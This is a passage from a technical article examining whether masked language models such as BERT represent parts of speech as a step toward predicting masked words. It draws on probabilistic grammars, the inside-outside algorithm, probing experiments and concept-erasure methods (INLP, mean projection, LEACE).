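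Like the earlier equation for words with one category each, this one holds for any way of grouping words, and in general it doesn't save any work. The last factor depends on the context, so even given the probability of every category, a predictor would still have to compute how likely each word is within its category at each gap.

That changes if the context affects the word only through the category. The last factor is then $P(w \mid k)$, a fixed table that a network could learn once and store in its weights. With the 36 Penn tags and BERT's 30,000 tokens, each context would have to supply only 35 numbers instead of 29,999. (The last number in each case follows from the others because probabilities add up to one.)

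### A small grammar

A probabilistic context-free grammar generates a sentence by starting with a root symbol and repeatedly replacing symbols according to rules. Each rule has a probability, and the probabilities of the rules for any one symbol add up to 1. In the version relevant here, some symbols are replaced by two symbols, while others, called pre-terminals, are replaced by a word. Pre-terminals correspond to parts of speech. The grammar is "context-free" because the probability of a rule depends only on the symbol it replaces, not on the symbols around it.

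This invented grammar has five words besides "the" and "barked".

| Symbol | Possible replacements, with probabilities |
|---|---|
| S (root) | NP Verb (1) |
| NP | Det Noun (0.45), Det Adj (0.05), Det Nom (0.5) |
| Nom | Adj Noun (0.8), Noun Noun (0.2) |
| Det | the (1) |
| Verb | barked (1) |
| Adj | old (0.5), small (0.3), stray (0.2) |
| Noun | dog (0.6), guard (0.3), stray (0.1) |

The grammar generates sentences such as "the dog barked", "the old guard barked" and "the guard dog barked". The probability of a sentence with a particular tree is the product of the probabilities of the rules in that tree.

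Suppose the pre-terminal at a gap is $A$. The word in the gap affects this product through a single factor, $P(A \to w)$. Write $\beta(A)$ for the total probability of generating all the other words with $A$ at the gap. Then

$$P(w, A, c) = \beta(A)\, P(A \to w)$$

Adding this up over all words gives $P(A, c) = \beta(A)$, because the word probabilities for $A$ add up to one. Dividing one by the other gives $P(w \mid A, c) = P(A \to w)$, so once the pre-terminal is known, the context has no further influence on the word. The whole prediction becomes

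$$P(w \mid c) = \sum_A P(A \to w)\, \frac{\beta(A)}{\sum_B \beta(B)}$$

In "the [MASK] dog barked", the masked word can be an adjective, as in "old dog", or a noun, as in "guard dog". For an adjective, $\beta$ is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24, where 0.6 is the probability of "dog" as a noun. For a noun, it is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.06. The probability of an adjective is therefore 0.24/(0.24 + 0.06) = 0.8. In "the [MASK] barked", $\beta$ is 0.05 for an adjective and 0.45 for a noun, so the probability of an adjective is 0.1.

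| Word in the gap | "the [MASK] dog barked" | "the [MASK] barked" |
|---|---|---|
| old | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| small | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| stray | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| dog | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| guard | 0.06 | 0.27 |

Each context determines one number, the probability of an adjective, which combines with the fixed table to give the probability of every word. "Stray" can belong to either category, so its probability in the first column is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.18. "Old" is five thirds as likely as "small" in both columns, and would be in any other gap.

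### The inside-outside algorithm

Only one or two trees fit each of these sentences, but a long sentence can have too many trees to list. The inside-outside algorithm, from 1979, avoids listing them by storing results for every span of consecutive words.

The inside probability $\alpha(A,i,j)$ is the probability that symbol $A$ turns into exactly the words from position $i$ to position $j$. For a single word it is $P(A \to w_i)$. For a longer span, the algorithm tries every rule and every place to split the span in two:

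$$\alpha(A,i,j) = \sum_{B,C} \sum_{k=i}^{j-1} P(A \to BC)\, \alpha(B,i,k)\, \alpha(C,k+1,j)$$

The outside probability $\beta(A,i,j)$ is the probability of generating everything except that span, with $A$ in its place. It is 1 for the root over the whole sentence, and the algorithm works down from there to shorter spans. $A$ may be the right or the left half of a larger symbol $B$, so there are two sums:

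$$\beta(A,i,j) = \sum_{B,C} \sum_{k=1}^{i-1} P(B \to CA)\, \alpha(C,k,i-1)\, \beta(B,k,j) + \sum_{B,C} \sum_{k=j+1}^{L} P(B \to AC)\, \alpha(C,j+1,k)\, \beta(B,i,k)$$

Here $L$ is the length of the sentence. In "the [MASK] dog barked", NP has an outside probability of 1 over the first three words, and Nom has an outside probability of 0.5 over "[MASK] dog". One more step down the tree gives 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24 for an adjective at the gap, as before.

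The outside probabilities of single positions are the $\beta(A)$ in the prediction formula. *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2023) uses this to prove that the inside-outside algorithm reaches the lowest possible masked loss on text from such a grammar, because the algorithm computes the true probability of every word.

When a sentence has several masks, the words next to a gap may be masked too. Zhao and colleagues handle this by treating [MASK] as an extra word that every pre-terminal produces with the same probability, say 15%, and scaling down the probabilities of the other words so that the total is still one. The masked sentences then have their own grammar, so the same algorithm applies. A masked neighbour has the same inside probability under every pre-terminal, so it gives no evidence about which one produced it.

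### Fitting the algorithm into a network

BERT's loss therefore rewards the results of this algorithm, at least on text generated by a grammar, but a network of BERT's size may not be able to run it. Zhao and colleagues constructed weights that make a network run the algorithm exactly. Each layer in the lower half computes the inside probabilities for spans one word longer than the layer below, and each layer in the upper half computes outside probabilities for shorter and shorter spans. One attention head in each layer handles one symbol of the grammar.

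The grammar derived from the Penn Treebank has about 1,600 symbols, 720 of them pre-terminals, so its word categories are much finer than the usual part-of-speech tags. For a sentence of 25 words, the exact network needs about 1,600 heads in each layer, 80,000 numbers per position and about 50 layers. BERT-base has 12 heads in each layer, 768 numbers per position and 12 layers.

They then looked for ways to reduce the computation. A few symbols account for most phrases, so they kept only the 20 most frequent phrase symbols and the 45 most frequent pre-terminals. Because the probabilities of different symbols are correlated, they also let each head compute a weighted combination of several symbols. The table shows how these changes affected F1 and perplexity. F1 measures how well the algorithm recovers the phrases of Penn Treebank sentences, pooled over all sentences. Perplexity is $e$ to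 the power of the average loss, so a perplexity of 50 means as much uncertainty as a choice among 50 equally likely words.

| Version of the algorithm | Heads per layer | Corpus F1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All symbols | about 1,600 | 75.9 | 50.8 |
| Frequent symbols only | 20 | 68.4 | 55.2 |
| Frequent symbols, combined | 15 | 68.2 | 55.5 |
| Frequent symbols, combined further | 10 | 61.7 | 57.1 |

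With 15 heads, the perplexity is only 9% above the optimum, and the parsing score is still far better than that of a baseline that always branches to the right, which scores under 40. The algorithm needs the outside probabilities of just 45 of the 720 pre-terminals at the gap to predict this well. So a fairly coarse set of categories can be enough for near-optimal prediction in text where only categories matter.

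The approximate network has a realistic number of heads but is unrealistically deep. For 25 words, it still needs 51 layers and 1,275 numbers per position.

### Probes on networks trained on grammar text

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained versions of RoBERTa on ten million sentences from their English grammar. These sentences have realistic structure but no coherent meaning. This addresses the objection that earlier probes on BERT might have guessed a sentence's structure from the meaning of its words.

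Depth made little difference to the predictions. The network with 12 layers and 12 heads reached a perplexity of 106.7 on new sentences, and one with a single layer reached 110.6. Cutting the number of heads to three gave a worse result, 117.4. The gap between these networks and the optimum is hard to judge, because the exact algorithm's perplexity of 50.8 comes from a separate test with one masked word per sentence.

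One set of probes predicted each sentence's tree. For each word, the probe predicted whether the smallest phrase containing that word and the next was higher or lower in the tree than the smallest phrase containing that word and the previous one. On the grammar's own sentences, a linear probe on the best layer of the 12-layer network scored an average F1 of 71.3 per sentence. The inside-outside algorithm scored 81.6, and probes on the word vectors below the first layer scored under 41. A probe trained on sentences from the grammar scored 64.3 on real sentences.

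However, much of this structure is local. A small neural probe scored 62.7 on the grammar's sentences when given only the word vectors of three adjacent words, taken before the first layer. The same kind of probe scored 73.7 when given the best layer's representations of a single word and the end-of-sentence marker. The scores also levelled off at layer 3 or 4, far too early for a network that processes spans one word longer in each layer.

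Other probes tested for the algorithm's intermediate results. They used the last layer's representations of a span's first and last words to predict the probability that the span formed a phrase. In Penn Treebank sentences, a small neural probe's predictions correlated with the true values at 0.93 for two-word spans and 0.77 for ten-word spans. The correlations for linear probes were 0.88 and 0.51.

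These correlations are less impressive when compared with a control in the style of Hewitt and Liang, in which the probes predict a random number assigned to each pair of words. The neural probe reached 0.66 on the control for two-word spans and 0.68 for ten-word spans. On ten-word spans, the linear probe predicted the random numbers better (0.58) than the real probabilities. So there is good evidence that the networks represent short phrases, but little that they represent long ones.

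None of these probes measured categories directly, because for each span Zhao and colleagues took the probability of the most likely symbol and ignored which symbol it was. It would be useful to probe for the outside probability of each pre-terminal at a masked position, the quantity in their theorem that matters most for word categories. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a trained network may use a very different method whose representations happen to contain these probabilities. The attention patterns only loosely fit their construction, in which each layer handles one span length. Heads in higher layers tended to attend to more distant positions, but heads within one layer attended at many different distances.

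### Hidden symbols in trees with sixteen leaves

A simpler grammar allows a closer comparison with the exact solution. In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) generated sequences from trees of one fixed shape. A root symbol produces two symbols, each of these produces two more, and after four rounds the 16 leaves form the visible sequence. All symbols, hidden or visible, come from the same set of four. A table $M_{abc}$ gives the probability that parent $a$ produces the pair $(b,c)$. Each pair has only one possible parent, so a complete sequence determines the whole tree.

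For trees of a fixed shape, the inside-outside algorithm reduces to belief propagation. Each node combines what the leaves below it imply about its symbol:

$$\nu(a) \propto \sum_{b,c} M_{abc}\, \nu_{\text{left}}(b)\, \nu_{\text{right}}(c)$$

For a visible leaf, $\nu$ is 1 for the actual symbol and 0 for the rest, while for a masked leaf it is the same for all four symbols. After these values reach the root, a pass back down combines them with information from the rest of the tree and gives the exact probabilities at the masked leaf.

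Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained a network with four layers and one attention head per layer to fill in one masked leaf per sequence. With enough training sequences (about 130,000 to 260,000), it matched the accuracy of belief propagation, and its probabilities for all four symbols were close to the exact ones. Matching the probabilities is a stricter test than matching the accuracy, since the training data contained only the correct symbols and not their probabilities.

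The network also agreed with belief propagation on sequences unlike its training data. On sequences of random symbols, the match was still good, though more scattered. Another test used sequences in which the upper levels of the tree no longer linked distant leaves. Belief propagation that wrongly assumes the full tree isn't the best predictor for these sequences, and the network had the same accuracy as this flawed version. This shared error is better evidence of a shared method than shared success, which any good predictor would show, but it isn't proof, because two different methods can compute the same function.

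Garnier-Brun and colleagues froze the network and trained a small two-layer probe for each combination of network layer and tree level to see where the network represents the hidden symbols. After the first layer, probes could read a leaf's parent accurately but not its more distant ancestors. Each later layer let them read one level higher, reaching the root after the fourth. The attention patterns also widened from pairs of leaves to larger blocks.

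These hidden symbols aren't quite word categories. A leaf's parent is more like a two-word phrase than a part of speech, because it produces two leaves together, so a masked leaf still depends on its visible sibling even when the parent is known. The probes also read ancestors at every position, not just at masks. The results are still relevant to word categories because they show that a network trained only to fill gaps can learn to represent hidden symbols without labels for them, starting with those nearest the leaves.

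A network with one layer per step would need eight layers, four to go up the tree and four to come down. Garnier-Brun and colleagues showed that four are enough if each position stores extra numbers so that both passes can run at once. With four symbols and four levels, 28 numbers per position are enough, and their trained network had 128. They present this four-layer design as a possible implementation, not as a description of the trained network. In a related task, predicting the root, networks with fewer layers than the tree has levels could also reach the best accuracy.

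### Short-range structure comes first in training

The same network learned the levels of the tree in order, from the leaves up. Garnier-Brun and colleagues compared its predictions during training with those of belief propagation algorithms that used only part of the tree. The network's predictions first came close to those of a version that left out most links between leaves. They then moved towards those of versions that included larger and larger blocks, and finally towards the exact solution. Accuracy on test sequences changed in a series of steps.

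This order may arise partly because correlations between symbols weaken with distance, so a network needs more data to detect the longer-range ones. In *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, Cagnetta and Wyart calculated these correlations for a similar family of grammars and found that longer-range correlations reveal deeper hidden symbols.

Models don't always learn simple parts first. Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025) found in *Unraveling Syntax* that small language models learned the subgrammars of a larger grammar in parallel. A subgrammar is a part of the grammar that can generate text on its own, which isn't the same as a level of a tree, so both results may well be right.

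### Where masked networks do worse

In larger trees, masked networks represent the lower levels well but the upper levels poorly. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, used seven-level grammars whose strings are often 200 to 350 symbols long and locally very ambiguous. They trained DeBERTa on masked prediction and several versions of GPT-2 on next-word prediction, all with 12 layers and 768 numbers per position. They trained linear probes on the last layer to read the hidden symbols above each position. These are the probes' accuracies, in per cent, for the hardest of their main grammars. The GPT-2 version in this comparison has the same kind of attention as DeBERTa.

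| Level of hidden symbol | DeBERTa (masked) | GPT-2 (next-word) | Untrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the visible symbols | 100 | 100 | 71.3 |
| One level up | 99.6 | 97.5 | 49.9 |
| Two levels up | 96.3 | 94.8 | 44.6 |
| Three levels up | 84.0 | 92.9 | 59.1 |
| Just below the root | 77.5 | 93.5 | 68.6 |

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that masked models struggle with deep structure. That conclusion is fair for the top two levels of their harder grammars, but DeBERTa did slightly better than GPT-2 at the levels below. On the easier grammars, DeBERTa scored above 99% almost everywhere.

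Their explanation is that a masked network can usually infer a missing symbol by matching patterns in perhaps 20 neighbours, so it rarely needs to work out the whole tree. They didn't test this directly, but it fits the other results. Garnier-Brun and colleagues' trees have only 16 leaves, so that many neighbours would cover the whole tree, and their masked network did represent the root. The explanation also fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that one layer predicts nearly as well as twelve.

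This weakness hardly matters for word categories, because parts of speech are the lowest hidden symbols in the tree. If a network works up the tree only until it has enough information to predict the masked word, it should represent these symbols best.

Allen-Zhu and Li also built grammars that imitate word categories more directly. Each grammar first generates a string of three kinds of symbol, then replaces each symbol with a word drawn at random from that symbol's set. The sets can overlap, as nouns and verbs do in English. After a GPT network was trained on strings with a vocabulary of 300 such words, its word vectors fell into groups according to the sets the words belonged to. They ran this experiment only on next-word models, so it is not yet known whether masked models do the same.

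### Hidden symbols in the middle layers, the prediction at the end

If a network works out hidden symbols to predict visible ones, the hidden symbols should be readable in earlier layers than the final prediction. The clearest example so far is *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (November 2026), in which Parley trained GPT-2-style networks to predict the last symbol of a sentence from all the others. This is the same as filling a mask at the end, although each position in these networks can use only the symbols to its left.

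The grammar has three levels of rules and eight symbols per level, and each symbol turns into either two or three others. A network therefore has to work out the shape of the tree as well as its symbols. Early in training the networks used only the two preceding symbols. If every rule produced three symbols, these two would leave about two candidates for the last one, so the loss would be $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. With both kinds of rule, a network can't tell from such a short stretch whether the sentence ends in a pair or a triple, and Parley calculates a loss of

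$$\ln 2 + \tfrac{3}{4} \ln 2 \approx 1.21$$

The networks' loss did level off near this value before it fell further. Each later drop came when linear probes could decode another hidden symbol.

At the end of training, probes could read the deepest hidden symbol from about the middle layer onwards in both six-layer and twelve-layer networks. The prediction of the last symbol kept improving through the second half of the network. When the trees always had the same shape, a three-layer network got better at the prediction with each layer, using one more level of the grammar each time, with no such division between earlier and later layers.

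We would expect this order if the network used hidden symbols to make its prediction. But the hidden symbol was at the end of a phrase early in the sentence, while the prediction was at the sentence's last visible symbol. Parley also didn't alter the hidden symbol to see whether the prediction changed. Like the ancestors in the other experiments, these symbols stand for phrases rather than word categories.

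### Why an optimal prediction doesn't reveal the method

A network might predict every gap perfectly without computing word categories. In the small grammar above, a program could predict the gap in "the [MASK] dog barked" without ever computing the probability that it is an adjective. The program would put each of the five words into the gap and compute the probability of the complete sentence, which is 0.12 for "old", 0.072 for "small", 0.054 for "stray", 0.036 for "dog" and 0.018 for "guard". Dividing each probability by their sum, 0.3, gives exactly the predictions in the table.

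A perfect word prediction is enough to work out the category probabilities, as long as the word probabilities of the categories are different enough. For example, if "old" accounts for half of all adjective occurrences and is never a noun, a probability of 0.4 for "old" implies a probability of 0.8 for an adjective. A successful category probe near the top of a network is therefore unsurprising on grammar text, whatever method the network uses. Only the lower layers can provide evidence about the order of the steps.

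The by-product explanation also fits these grammars well. In a perfect predictor, the scores of "old" and "small" differ by the same amount in every gap. The network can produce this constant difference by giving the two words identical columns in the output table and different fixed biases. We would therefore expect groups of word vectors much like those Allen-Zhu and Li found.

### How real text differs

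In real text, context also affects the choice of word within a category. The small grammar gives "dog" a probability of 0.12 in "the [MASK] dog barked", twice that of "guard", although "guard dog" is the far more common phrase. A grammar based only on the Penn tags would make the same kind of mistake with "Marie Curie [MASK] the ribbon". It would rank "said" above "cut" because it would order past-tense verbs by their overall frequency.

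The category may even be the smaller part of the problem. With the earlier figures for the Curie sentence, 0.9 for past-tense verbs and 0.3 for "cut" among them, the loss splits into two parts:

$$-\ln(0.9 \times 0.3) = 0.11 + 1.20$$

Knowing the category for certain would remove only the 0.11. These numbers are invented, but the exact word is usually much harder to infer than its category.

The formula would fit real text more closely if the categories were finer. A grammar could have a separate pre-terminal for verbs for things people do to ribbons, and the 720 pre-terminals of Zhao and colleagues are a step in that direction. But finer categories simplify the task less, and if every word had its own category, predicting the category would be the same as predicting the word.

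Experiments on a pure grammar of this kind also can't show whether a network relies on categories, because the context gives information about the missing word only through its pre-terminal. If an experimenter removed all of that information from the gap, the best remaining prediction would be the overall frequency of each word, whether the network used the category as a step or only produced it as a by-product. A removal test can distinguish these cases only on text where the context gives information about a word beyond its category, as it does in real text.

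## Removing category information and testing word prediction

Probes can read properties that a network doesn't need, as Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy found in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), so a successful probe doesn't show that BERT uses the category to predict the word. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues call a readable trace "functional" if the model relies on it and "spurious" if it doesn't. A property must still be readable for a network to use it, because a network can't use information that its representations lack.

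In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested more directly whether BERT uses category information to predict words. They removed that information from its representations, let it finish its predictions, and counted how many more words it got wrong.

### Iterative nullspace projection

To remove a category, Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had tested mainly by removing gender from word vectors. It starts with a linear classifier that predicts the category. The classifier has a matrix $C$ with one row of 768 numbers per category, and it computes its scores for a representation $h$ as $Ch$. The nullspace of $C$ is the set of vectors for which all these scores are zero. Projecting $h$ onto the nullspace removes everything that this classifier used. If $C$ has a single row $c$, the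 projection is

$$h' = Ph, \qquad P = I - \frac{c\,c^\top}{\|c\|^2}$$

A new classifier can often still find the category in what remains, so INLP trains one on the projected representations, projects again, and continues until the latest classifier does hardly better than always choosing the most common category. After $m$ rounds, the full projection is

$$P = P_m \cdots P_2 P_1$$

In the earlier example, the nouns are at (1, 1) and (2, 1) and the verbs are at (3, 3) and (4, 2). The classifier with the widest margin has the direction (1, 1). Removing that direction leaves only the difference $x - y$, which is 0 and 1 for the nouns and 0 and 2 for the verbs. No boundary now separates the two groups perfectly, but a cut at 1.5 still classifies three of the four words correctly. A second round therefore removes $x - y$ too, which leaves nothing of the original two dimensions.

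BERT's representations have many dimensions, but each round can remove as many directions as there are categories. For 12 coarse part-of-speech tags, 20 rounds removed 240 directions. Removing that many could harm predictions regardless of what information they contained, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

They ran another control to check whether losing the category could explain the drop in accuracy. They attached 32 numbers representing the true category to each damaged representation, then retrained the output step. If accuracy recovered, the missing category was enough to account for the drop.

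### Accuracy at masked positions

These accuracies are the percentages of masked words that BERT-base predicted correctly after Elazar and colleagues removed each property from its last layer.

| Property | Directions removed | Intact BERT | Random directions removed | Property removed | True label restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine part of speech (45 tags) | 675 | 56.98 | 24.69 | 6.01 | 59.51 |
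| Coarse part of speech (12 tags) | 240 | 56.98 | 54.55 | 33.28 | 66.49 |
| Named entity | 95 | 57.71 | 56.88 | 48.39 | 60.35 |
| Start of a phrase | 35 | 57.71 | 57.46 | 56.89 | 60.97 |
| End of a phrase | 52 | 57.71 | 57.27 | 56.19 | 60.80 |

(The accuracy of intact BERT differs slightly because the last three tests used a different collection of text.)

Removing the coarse tags lowered word-prediction accuracy by about 21 points more than removing random directions did, and removing named-entity types lowered it by 8.5 points more. Information about phrase boundaries was readable but apparently unused, at least in the last layer. A probe correctly identified whether a hidden word started a phrase 86% of the time, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer, yet removing this information hardly affected the predictions.

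Accuracy counts only whether the top prediction is right. Elazar and colleagues therefore also measured how much the whole distribution over the vocabulary changed, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence

$$D_{KL} = \sum_w p(w)\,\log \frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

$p$ is the prediction before the removal and $q$ is the prediction after it. Removing coarse-tag information changed the prediction by 3.36, while removing the matching random directions changed it by 0.45. For named entities, the changes were 1.39 and 0.10, respectively.

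Removing entity types must have worsened BERT's predictions of ordinary words as well as names, perhaps because BERT began to predict names where ordinary words belonged. About 86% of the words in that sample were outside any name. If only the other 14% were affected, BERT's accuracy on them would have to fall by about 67 percentage points to lower the overall accuracy by 9.3 points, and BERT probably doesn't predict that many names correctly even with entity types intact.

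Restoring the true labels raised accuracy above that of intact BERT in every row of the table. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the true category of a hidden word is a hint that intact BERT never received. A fairer baseline would give intact representations the same hint and the same retraining. Accuracy also recovered only to 59.51% with the fine tags but to 66.49% with the coarse ones, even though a fine tag is the better hint, so removing 675 directions probably destroyed a lot of information besides the tags.

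### Determiners lose far more than nouns

The average effect of removing the coarse tags hides large differences between classes of words.

| Class of hidden word | Intact BERT | Random directions removed | Coarse tags removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 82.29 | 83.53 | 16.64 |
| Conjunction | 78.01 | 72.94 | 4.28 |
| Pronoun | 70.29 | 61.93 | 33.23 |
| Verb | 46.72 | 44.85 | 34.99 |
| Adjective | 46.41 | 42.63 | 34.56 |
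| Noun | 42.91 | 38.94 | 34.26 |

Determiners lost 65.66 points, while nouns lost only 8.65. Random removal alone lowered the score for nouns by about 4 points, so less than 5 points of their loss was specific to the tags.

After the removal, BERT often predicted content words where function words belonged. In the sentences that Elazar and colleagues inspected, "and" became "rotate", "of" became "say" and "a" became "final". At 12,700 positions where they hid a determiner, conjunction or punctuation mark, BERT predicted a noun or a verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times afterwards.

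A further experiment removed one distinction at a time, such as the one between determiners and all other words. Removing the determiner distinction lowered BERT's overall accuracy from 56.98% to 51.04%. Accuracy fell only to 55.79% when the noun distinction was removed, slightly below the 56.05% to 56.49% left by removing random directions.

These differences make sense whether or not BERT uses categories as a step in predicting words. English has so few common determiners that knowing a masked word is a determiner nearly identifies it, so removing the category removes most of BERT's information about the word. Knowing that a masked word is a noun still leaves thousands of candidates, and when BERT predicts a noun correctly, the context has often narrowed the choice in other ways, such as by topic. The 24-point fall for coarse tags is therefore weak evidence about how BERT predicts nouns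 and verbs.

### A random control that removed everything

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for parts of speech and dependency labels. For coarse tags, accuracy was 33.29% after INLP and 54.29% after random removal, almost the same as in the original experiment. For fine tags, however, accuracy was 13.94% after INLP and only 4.67% after random removal. Because the random control did more damage than INLP, this rerun gives no evidence that BERT uses fine tags.

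But the control seems to have failed here. INLP removed 900 directions for the fine tags, although a representation has only 768 dimensions. Its directions overlapped heavily, so the number of independent dimensions in the test data fell from 760 to 320. Nine hundred random directions would overlap much less and cover the whole space, so removing them would leave BERT nothing to base a prediction on.

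In the original study, accuracy also fell to exactly 4.67% when INLP removed 820 directions to erase dependency labels such as "subject" and "object", and removing random directions gave the same result. BERT presumably scores 4.67% when the representation is empty and it predicts the same token in every gap, so this result can't show whether BERT uses dependency labels.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the differences between the two studies mainly to random factors in INLP, such as the starting weights of its classifiers, which affect how many rounds it needs. A more basic problem is that INLP needs so many rounds, which Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, attribute to the kind of classifier it uses. The classifier maximizes the gap between two groups, so the points near the boundary determine its direction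 and most of the others have no influence. Projecting along this direction can therefore leave most of the points in the two groups well separated.

In the experiments on gender in word vectors in "Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush", iterative nullspace projection (INLP) needed 10 to 15 rounds to do what the paper's own method did with a single projection. Adding random projections to that single one had the same side effects on the vectors as INLP. This suggests that INLP's later rounds mostly do random damage.

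### Mean projection and LEACE

Their method, mean projection, removes the direction that connects the average representations of two classes. In the four-word example, the nouns average (1.5, 1) and the verbs (3.5, 2.5), so the direction is (2, 1.5). What remains is proportional to $3x - 4y$, which is −1 and 2 for the nouns and −3 and 4 for the verbs. Both classes now average 0.5, and one of the two dimensions survives. If there are more than two classes, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues compute one direction per class:

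$$w_i = \mu_i - \mu_{\text{rest}}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average representation in class $i$, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is the average of all other representations. This gives 45 directions for the fine tags and 12 for the coarse ones.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear removal succeeds exactly when all classes have the same average representation. Assume the linear classifier's loss is convex, as standard training losses are. By Jensen's inequality, replacing every representation with its class average can't raise the classifier's expected loss. If the averages are equal, the classifier then receives the same input every time and can't beat a constant guess, so it can't beat one on the original representations either. They also proved the converse, that if no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, the averages must be equal.

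(The theorem is about loss, not accuracy. In the four-word example, a cut at 3 still puts three of the four words on the right side, but training with a standard loss wouldn't find it.)

Many projections make the averages equal. LEACE, short for "least-squares concept erasure", is the one that changes the representations least on average. Its formula is

$$r(h) = h - S^{+} Q\, S\,(h - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all representations. The matrix $S$ rescales the representations so that they vary equally in every direction, $Q$ keeps only the part that lies along the differences between class averages, and $S^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. LEACE then subtracts the result from $h$. Like mean projection, it moves each representation only along the directions in which the class averages differ, but it also takes correlations with other directions into account when it decides how far.

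These are the accuracies that Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured at masked positions. Intact BERT scored 56.98%.

| Method | Fine tags removed | Matching random removal | Coarse tags removed | Matching random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 13.94 | 4.67 | 33.29 | 54.29 |
| Mean projection | 34.20 | 56.69 | 48.56 | 56.87 |
| LEACE | 37.60 | 56.58 | 50.44 | 56.74 |

With the newer methods, random removal does almost no harm, so it is a sensible control again. Removing the fine tags with LEACE lowers word prediction performance by 19 points more than random removal does, and removing the coarse tags lowers it by 6 points more. The effect is real, but for coarse tags it is less than a third of the 21 points found with INLP.

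The newer methods also seem to preserve more of the other information. After LEACE, a new probe's accuracy on the fine tags fell from 78% to 16%, close to the 13% it would get by always choosing the most common tag. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues restored the true labels, BERT reached 66.80% with fine tags and 64.78% with coarse ones, so the fine tags were now more useful, as expected.

Function words still suffered most. Determiners lost about 68 points with either method. Nouns lost 5 points with mean projection and none with LEACE, and verbs lost none with either. (The paper presents this as a result for visible words, but intact BERT's accuracies in it, 54% for nouns and 42% for verbs, look like those for masked positions. The percentages also suggest that the sample had only 34 determiners.)

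Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report a single run of each experiment. They did not retest named entities, because the original data was unavailable and they expected little from a retest. They write that INLP gave no clear results for named entities, but removing that information did clearly more damage than removing random directions. The evidence that BERT uses entity types therefore still comes from INLP alone. Judging by the results for coarse tags, the true effect is probably smaller than the original 8.5 points.

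### Why the last layer is a weak test

All these accuracies were measured after removing category information from the last layer, just before BERT scores the words. A drop in accuracy there may mean only that words of the same category have similar output columns, which is the by-product explanation.

In the earlier output table, "dog" has the column (3, 1), "cat" (3, −1), "ran" (−3, 1) and "sat" (−3, −1). If a gap hides "dog", the gap's final representation might be (1, 1). The horizontal direction separates nouns from verbs, so removing the category changes the representation to (0, 1).

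| Word | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 4 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.44 |
| cat | 2 | 0.12 | −1 | 0.06 |
| ran | −2 | 0.002 | 1 | 0.44 |
| sat | −4 | 0.0003 | −1 | 0.06 |

"Dog" now ties with "ran". The prediction gets worse in the same way that Elazar and colleagues observed, with words from the wrong class becoming likely. But this would happen however the network arrived at (1, 1), whether it first computed that the missing word is a noun and used that to choose one, or moved straight towards the column for "dog".

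Removing category information from the last layer can show that the final scores depend on directions that distinguish categories, but not that BERT computed the category before predicting the word. To test that, researchers have to remove the category information from an earlier layer, while BERT is still computing its prediction.

### Removal in earlier layers

Elazar and colleagues used INLP to remove category information from one layer at a time, letting the remaining layers run as usual. At masked positions, removing the coarse tags harmed word prediction most around layer 3 and at layer 12, compared with removing random directions. The most important layer for named entities was layer 4, and the most important for phrase boundaries were layers 5 to 7. This suggests that BERT may use information about phrase boundaries before the last layer, even though removing it from the last layer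 makes almost no difference.

The peak around layer 3 is striking because probes could read the coarse tags accurately only in the last layers. Later layers also recovered little of the removed information. After removal from layer 2, probes on the later layers identified only 33% to 42% of the tags, compared with 84% in the last layer of intact BERT and 32% for always choosing the most common tag. These results are consistent with early layers forming a rough estimate of the category that later layers build on.

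This is the best evidence so far that categories are a step towards predicting the word, but it has serious weaknesses. One is that the projection may have changed the wrong positions. At layer 2, most of the clues to a gap's category are still in the representations of the neighbouring words. If the experiment had changed only the gap, attention in the later layers could still have collected those clues. The paper mentions excluding only BERT's special symbols, such as the one that separates passages, so the projection seems to have changed the neighbouring words too. BERT may therefore have failed because it lost information about the context, rather than an early guess about the gap.

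Lasri and colleagues found that the effect of removing grammatical number from BERT depends heavily on where it is removed. They used sentences like "The boy that holds the keys [MASK] to the movies", where the correct prediction is "goes" rather than "go", and removed number at either the subject or the gap. Removing it at the subject made predictions worse only up to layer 8, while removing it at the gap did so only after layer 9. Probes could already detect number at the gap by the middle layers, but BERT could evidently recover it from elsewhere when it was removed there that early.

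They could also rule out general damage from the projection, because applying the projection for verbs to the subject noun, or the projection for nouns to the gap, had almost no effect. Much of the information about number reached the gap indirectly. Accuracy fell by only about 10 points when they stopped the gap from attending to the subject, but by up to 40 when they stopped every position from attending to it.

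The results by layer may also depend on INLP. Belrose and colleagues repeated the test with LEACE, but only on visible words. Removing coarse tags with LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11. INLP, which removed 360 dimensions where LEACE removed 17, had its largest effect at layer 6. Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest effect for visible words at layer 11, measured against random removal. Layer 11 is late for a property that the pipeline claim assigns to the early layers.

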